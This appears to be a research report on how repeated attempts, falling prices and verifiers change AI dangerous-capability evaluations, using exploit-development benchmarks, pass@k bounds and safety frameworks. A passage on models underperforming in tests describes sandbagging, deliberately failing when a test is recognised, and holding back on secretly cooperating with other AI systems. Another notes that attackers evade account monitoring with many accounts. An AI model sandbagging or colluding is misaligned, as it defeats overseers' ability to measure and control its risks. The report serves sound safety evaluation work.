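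Ben Asher and colleagues predicted at the time that models were unlikely to remain much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them for very long, and the Mythos Preview results bore this out within about a month. The two successes were good grounds for expecting improvement, because they showed that a model could already complete every step, but they provided no basis for predicting its size or timing. Ben Asher and colleagues based their forecast on the general rate of progress, and even that would probably have given too late a date. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI put the model's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the trend.

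There is also no evidence that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on rare successes of this kind. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model to develop exploits, and they attribute that ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Partial successes offered a stronger signal. Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control in 38 of the 250 formal trials (15.2%). However, partial control does not always lead to a working exploit. With the two easiest flaws removed, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials but rarely went beyond partial control.

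### Jumps from zero

Other tests of the same two models show how much the outcome can vary. The table counts only full successes.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 250 trials | 2 (0.8%) | 181 (72.4%) |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 15 (1.7%) | 157 (17.5%) |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 0 | 21 (51%) |
| OSS-Fuzz, about 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 (0.14%) |

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two academic benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit a known flaw in widely used software. Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded on either ExploitGym or the Firefox test, but its successor did four times as well on one as on the other. This may be partly because ExploitGym's flaws are all different, so Opus 4.6's score of 1.7% could mean that it reliably exploited a few easy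 flaws and had almost no chance with the rest.

ExploitBench is the clearest counterexample to forecasting from rare successes. It tests models on 41 since-fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model had three trials per flaw in each of two settings. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so with any flaw using the same agent software. One other model succeeded with two flaws using its own proprietary software, so the choice of software explains some of the zero scores.

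Some of the earlier models may also have had a small chance of success that the trials were too few to reveal. Six failures on one flaw are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, and all 246 failures together are compatible with an average rate of up to 1.2%.

In the OSS-Fuzz test that Carlini and colleagues describe, each model made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while the newer Mythos Preview did so ten times. A test with a few hundred runs would probably have missed these rare successes.

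A model's success rate can rise from almost nothing even if no one has sampled a success, because training can improve the separate steps. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 25% of the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If practice on ordinary programming raises that to 80% per step, it will succeed about 11% of the time. Evaluators could have anticipated this rise by scoring each step, but not by measuring pass@k for the whole task.

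ExploitBench scores 16 intermediate steps. On that scale, models from Opus 4.6 onwards had already made progress inside the V8 sandbox, and the next major obstacle was escaping it. An evaluator could have identified that obstacle, but not predicted that the next model would overcome it in more than half the cases.

### What falling prices buy

Later models also change the cost of an attempt. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, an ability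 that only the most expensive models have today could become cheap within a year or two.

A fixed budget buys 13 times as many attempts each year only if the buyer switches to whichever model reaches the old score most cheaply. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of using the same model fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, and that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

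Suppose $10,000 buys 1,000 attempts today, and each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 9.5%. The table shows the same budget a year later, assuming the success rate per attempt stays the same.

| What stays the same | Estimate from | Attempts for $10,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Zhu | 1,100 | 10% |
| Quality | Zhu | 2,100 | 19% |
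| Benchmark score | *The Price of Progress* | 5,000–10,000 | 39–63% |
| Benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | 13,000 | 73% |

The last three rows depend on the doubtful assumption that a cheaper model with the same average score is as likely to succeed on the hardest tasks. The trained models that Yue and colleagues studied did better than the original models with a single attempt but worse with hundreds. If a cheap model reaches an old score through similar training, 13 times as many attempts may raise the chance of a rare success by much less than the table shows.

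Price estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have appeared in training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated annual price change shifted by a factor of about 1.6. Zhu also found that the price of completing a task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The price of long hacking tasks may follow this pattern more closely than it follows the price of answering exam questions.

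Multiplying the 13-fold figure by a new model's higher success rate would count the same progress twice, because the figure already includes the effect of better models. On the Firefox test, the average number of attempts per success fell from 125 to 1.4 between the two models. Even if no price changed, the cost per success fell too, unless an attempt with Mythos Preview cost about 90 times as much as one with the earlier model.

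When checking is expensive, lowering the price of attempts allows few additional attempts. If an attempt costs $10 and its check costs $100, a 13-fold fall in the price of attempts lowers the combined cost from $110 to about $101, so a fixed budget buys only 9% more attempts.

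## What repeated sampling implies for capability thresholds

Cheaper attempts can make a model more dangerous even if the model does not change, but capability thresholds often describe only what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. The definition does not specify a number of attempts, a budget or a verifier.

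Those details can change the answer completely. The table shows a model that succeeds at some task on 0.2% of attempts.

| How someone uses the model | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.2% |
| Ten attempts, as in many tests | 2.0% |
| 50 attempts, because each check takes a week of laboratory work | 9.5% |
| 1,000 attempts with a perfect verifier | 86% |
| 1,000 attempts, picking one that a verifier with a 1% false positive rate accepts | 17% |
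| Unlimited attempts on a live network, where the defender notices 5% of failures and then shuts the attacker out | 3.9% |

Whether this model "can do" the task depends on which row of the table applies. A complete claim would be that the model has an 86% chance of breaking in if it gets 1,000 attempts at $10 each and a private copy of the target to test them on.

Some capability thresholds already partly account for the resources available to users or the cost of using a model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns what a well-resourced team, such as a program with millions of dollars, could do with a model towards creating a new chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns whether models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

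A developer can also act on a threshold before settling such details. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and tightened security and monitoring around the model. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as having the ability "with the right tools and access". Astra's strong early results gave OpenAI a reason to act. But when a model fails every attempt at every task, "cannot rule out" is a much weaker signal, because small tests can rule out very little.

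### What developers and the EU require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed rules on elicitation. They cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code commit to at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting inference compute, scaffolding and tools. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also give evaluators enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

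The Code sets no minimum number of attempts. It lets a company skip independent outside evaluation of a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must not score materially higher on some quick benchmarks. If those benchmarks allow only one attempt per task, they can miss a gap that appears only with many attempts. Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of two open models reversed as the number of responses grew. The Code does tell companies to include a safety margin for measurement error, which could cover such cases if companies account for the number of attempts when they set it.

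OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, similarly aims to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could extract. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats any one-time result as a lower bound, because elicitation methods keep improving. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

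Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google seeks to test each model with appropriate amounts of inference compute, so that the results also cover the systems people will probably build with the model. Because others may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than Google puts into testing for them, the framework calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for automated AI research. Google does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into that than it does, so its own research progress is useful evidence.

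Anthropic has moved away from numerical rules. An early version of its policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements, including one to match the expected efforts of attackers, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. The July 2026 version has no rule on elicitation or inference compute and instead commits Anthropic to publishing a report every three to six months with its evaluation results and its reasoning about the risk.

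Many other companies have no rule either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, counts seven company policies that address elicitation and 12 that address accountability. The seven include Anthropic's, so the count probably reflects an earlier version of that policy.

"Match the attacker" is a sensible standard, but outsiders cannot check it without numbers. One developer could honestly believe that 30 attempts match a typical attacker, while another assumes 30,000. A fixed number in a framework would soon be outdated, because the price of an attempt falls quickly. It would be more useful for developers to publish, with each test, the attacker they assumed and the number of attempts they think that attacker could afford.

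### How many attempts evaluators make

A July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded how many attempts developers reported. The table combines these counts with tests from 2026. The last column gives the highest success rate on one task that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with failing every attempt.

| Test | Year | Attempts per task | p may still be as high as |
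|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking exercises | 2025 | 30 | 9.5% |
| OpenAI, hacking exercises | 2025 | 12 | 22% |
| Anthropic, long virology tasks | 2025 | 5 | 45% |
| OpenAI, self-improvement tasks | 2025 | often 1 | 95% |
| Joint government tests, hacking exercises | 2026 | 10 | 26% |
| AISI, hacking exercises | 2026 | 5 | 45% |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 2026 | 6 (3 in each of two settings) | 39% |

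Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 rows. None of the later tests in the table used more attempts per task than Anthropic's 30, but some allowed much longer attempts. Token limits ranged from 2.5 million per attempt in the joint government tests to 100 million in AISI's simulated network attack. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 update, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also recorded flexible token limits in hacking tests. Longer attempts uncover abilities that short ones miss, but five failed long attempts are not much stronger evidence than five failed short ones about what would happen in a thousand attempts.

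Evaluators have also used different measures for different domains. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, OpenAI reported consensus@32, which counts a question as solved only if the most common of 32 answers is right. That suits a user who cannot check the answers, whereas pass@12 suits a hacker who can see whether an attack worked. Using pass@32 for the biology questions would have counted lucky guesses as solutions.

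### What 400 failures leave open

Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, and all 400 attempts fail. If the tasks are equally hard, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/400}\approx 0.75\%.$$

At that rate, 1,000 attempts at any one task would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one success. If the tasks differ in difficulty, the success rate on any one of them could be as high as 26%.

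Now suppose the evaluator wants to show that an attacker who makes k attempts has less than a probability r of succeeding. The number of failures needed, with no successes, is

$$n=k\,\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-r)}\approx\frac{3k}{r}\quad\text{for small } r.$$

For k = 1,000 and r = 10%, the test requires about 28,400 failures in a row. At $10 per attempt, roughly the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, it would cost about $284,000. An evaluator who pays the same price per attempt as the attacker must always spend about 28 times the attacker's budget to meet this standard.

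| Attacker's budget | Attempts at $10 each | Failures needed | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 2,800 | $28,000 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 28,400 | $284,000 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 284,000 | $2.8 million |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 2.8 million | $28 million |

These figures are for a single task or a set of equally hard tasks. Testing 40 tasks separately against an attacker with $10,000 would take 1.1 million attempts and cost $11.4 million.

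The test is also hard to pass, even for a model below the permitted level. If the model's true chance of success within 1,000 attempts is 5%, half the permitted level, it has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 28,400 attempts and so failing the test. After one success, the evaluator would need about 45,000 attempts in total, with no second success, to support the same claim.

A large developer could afford to do this for one or two chosen tasks, and it may be worth the money for a task that represents a catastrophic attack. But the developer cannot do this for every task and every plausible attacker. Evaluators therefore need either a forecast from a smaller test, even though such forecasts can have large errors, or a different kind of argument, such as evidence that an attacker could not recognise a success.

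### Errors in both directions

A standard hacking exercise can understate the risk from a well-funded attacker because it allows too few attempts. It can also overstate the risk because it provides a target that resets, a perfect verifier and no defender, advantages that a real attacker may lack.

The two errors do not reliably cancel. In this section's first table, a ten-attempt test would put the model's chance of success at 2%. That is close to the 3.9% for an attacker on a watched live network, but far below the 86% for an attacker with a private copy and 1,000 attempts. A 1,000-attempt test would give the right figure for the second attacker but overestimate the first one's chances 22-fold.

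In biology, a test that allows a model many attempts and checks them against an answer key could badly overstate the danger. A model might produce one correct laboratory protocol among 1,000, which the evaluator could find by comparing each with the key, but a beginner would have to try them one by one in a laboratory. For such tasks, evaluators could limit the model to the number of attempts an attacker could check, even if the model could easily generate more.

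A developer that underestimates a model may release dangerous abilities without safeguards and be unable to undo the harm, while one that overestimates it may withhold a useful tool from people who would use it to repair software or develop medicines. This is a good reason to lean towards more attempts where the possible harm is catastrophic, but not to assume that every attacker has a perfect verifier.

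### When a test puts a limit on the risk

More attempts help only if the test is a good substitute for the real threat. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit on harm. A developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a similar or easier task, gets the best performance it can, and extrapolates to real use. The limit holds only if the people and models in the test are at least as dangerous as the ones they stand in for.

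A red team, a group that tries to misuse the model on the developer's behalf, stands in for human attackers. Redwood Research considers this substitution fairly simple because it only requires comparing the two groups' labour and skill. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the group of all lone terrorists who might use the model.

When a verifier can check attempts with little effort, the comparison also has to include compute. Suppose a skilled red team succeeds on 1% of attempts and makes 30, while a less skilled attacker succeeds on 0.1% and makes 10,000. The red team has a 26% chance of at least one success, but the attacker is almost certain to succeed. A red team that is more skilled than the attacker can therefore still underestimate the risk if it makes far fewer attempts.

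The comparison also goes out of date as people publish better scaffolding and training methods. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation regularly, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's secure servers. If its weights are public or stolen, the developer can still discover that the model has become more dangerous but can no longer restrict access.

#### Models that underperform in tests

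A harder problem is that the model may do worse in the test than in real use. It may deliberately underperform (sandbagging), avoid harmful tasks even after being trained to be purely helpful, or imitate a person's approach instead of using a better one.

The 28,400 failures put an upper limit on the success rate under test conditions. If the model fails deliberately because it recognises the test, evaluators cannot infer from these failures how often it would succeed for an attacker, even if they run more attempts.

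One remedy is to train a version of the model to help with everything, including some dangerous tasks. Redwood Research expects this to remove a general reluctance to cause harm, since that reluctance would also show up during training. The training may not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tests.

Another remedy is to train the model directly on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. Redwood Research gives an example with ten tasks, randomly split into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training never corrects the problem.

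Training on human demonstrations can also hide what a model could do with repeated attempts. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to work like people might check less often and so benefit less from the verifier.

The essay expressed doubt that the models of the time could sandbag in such a targeted way, but a developer would have to show for each new model that it cannot. OpenAI's framework describes two planned responses to sandbagging: elicitation that overcomes it, or a conservative upper estimate of the model's true performance.

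### Ways to improve thresholds

#### Reporting the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a function of inference compute, and comparing model generations over the same wide range of compute. The curve indicates what people could do with different budgets, from those with little money at the low end to well-funded attackers at the high end. AISI also wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tightly restricted test.

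This takes almost no extra work, because an evaluator who makes n attempts per task already has the data for every k up to n. If the model never succeeds, the evaluator can publish the upper limit for each k instead of a row of zeros. For the 400 failures above, again assuming equally hard tasks, the upper limit on pass@k is 7% for ten attempts, 53% for 100 and 99.9% for 1,000. Readers would see that the test is reassuring about casual misuse but not about persistent attackers.

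A curve does not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone still has to choose which point on it matters.

#### Matching attempts to an attacker's budget

One way to choose is to estimate what a particular attacker could afford. If an attacker has a budget M, and each attempt costs a and each check costs v, the number of attempts is

$$k=\frac{M}{a+v}.$$

The EU Code describes an attacker that could serve as a starting point, although the description belongs to the Code's security rules. The attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If each attempt costs €10, that budget buys 100,000 attempts when checks are free, about 9,000 when each check costs €100, and about 100 when each check is a €10,000 laboratory test. A single standard of "match the attacker" therefore leads to very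 different numbers of attempts in different domains, which is an advantage over applying a rule such as pass@30 to everything.

Nobody knows attackers' budgets with much confidence, which makes it hard to choose k, the number of attempts to assume. A fixed budget also buys more attempts as prices fall, so a developer who tests a model only once should choose the k that attackers could afford at the end of the period in which people will use the model.

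#### Thresholds on cost per success

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. A threshold could require stronger safeguards once a model can produce, say, a working exploit for a major browser for less than a set amount. This would treat a cheap model that needs 1,000 attempts the same as an expensive one that needs two, if the total cost is equal. The amount could reflect what human specialists charge for the work, much as Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares the cost of models with that of its staff.

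If all n attempts fail, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, so a success costs at least about n/3 times the price of an attempt, or a third of the total spent. The 400 failures at $10 each cost $4,000, so they show only that a success costs more than about $1,300. To support a claim that a success costs more than $100,000, an evaluator would have to spend about $300,000 without a success.

The evaluator has to calculate the cost per success separately for each task. If each attempt costs $10 and a model succeeds 10% of the time on one of 40 tasks and never on the others, a success costs an average of $4,000 when attempts are spread evenly across all 40 tasks, but only $100 for an attacker who attempts just the feasible one.

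How high the cost per success needs to be also depends on the harm. A cost of $1 million per success would deter most thieves, but not a government or a well-funded group trying to start a pandemic. For catastrophic harms, cost per success is more useful for ranking risks than for declaring a model safe.

#### Safety margins

A margin requires a developer to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level, and it may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety buffer too small. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

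It is hard to know how large a margin should be. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in the first year of its policy, it did not design its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. Some evaluations that year also lacked best-of-N sampling, although Anthropic thought a serious underestimate was unlikely.

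Repeated sampling adds another difficulty, because a model can score zero on a test and still reach the capability threshold. To keep pass@1,000 below 10%, a model's success rate per attempt has to stay below about 0.01%. A model exactly at that limit would fail all 400 attempts in the example 96% of the time, so even the strictest rule, in which a single success triggers safeguards, would usually miss it.

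The margin therefore has to apply to something the model can already do, such as an easier version of the task or an intermediate step. In the Firefox test, an alert based on partial control would have been much harder to miss than one based on Claude Opus 4.6's rare full successes. The alert would also have needed to come early enough for people to prepare for the next model's very large jump.

#### Limits on repeated queries

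Developers can also restrict how often someone tries, as a safeguard once a model has crossed a capability threshold. The restriction does not move the model back below the threshold, because the model can still do the same things. OpenAI's framework lists usage monitoring among its possible defences, to stop malicious users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm.

The same arithmetic applies to a provider monitoring its accounts as to a defender watching a live network. If the provider has a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and closes the account when it notices one, an attacker with one account has about a 1% chance of ever succeeding at a task with a 0.01% success rate per attempt. With 10,000 unmonitored attempts, the chance would be 63%. But an attacker who can open 100 separate accounts also has a 63% chance. Monitoring therefore works much better if the provider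 can verify who its customers are or link accounts that belong to the same person.

Large attacks may be easy to notice, since a thousand attempts of up to 50 million tokens each could use 50 billion tokens. But defenders also make thousands of attempts to find flaws in software, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD, so a provider cannot treat heavy use as proof of bad intent. OpenAI's framework allows access to be limited to trusted users, which could let defenders make many attempts while others face stricter limits.

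Monitoring also takes compute. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the share varies widely between uses.

Query limits don't apply to an attacker who steals the weights and runs the model privately. A developer that relies on these limits should therefore evaluate the model twice, once with the number of attempts its limits allow, to decide whether to offer access, and once with the much larger number a thief could make, to decide how well to protect the weights.
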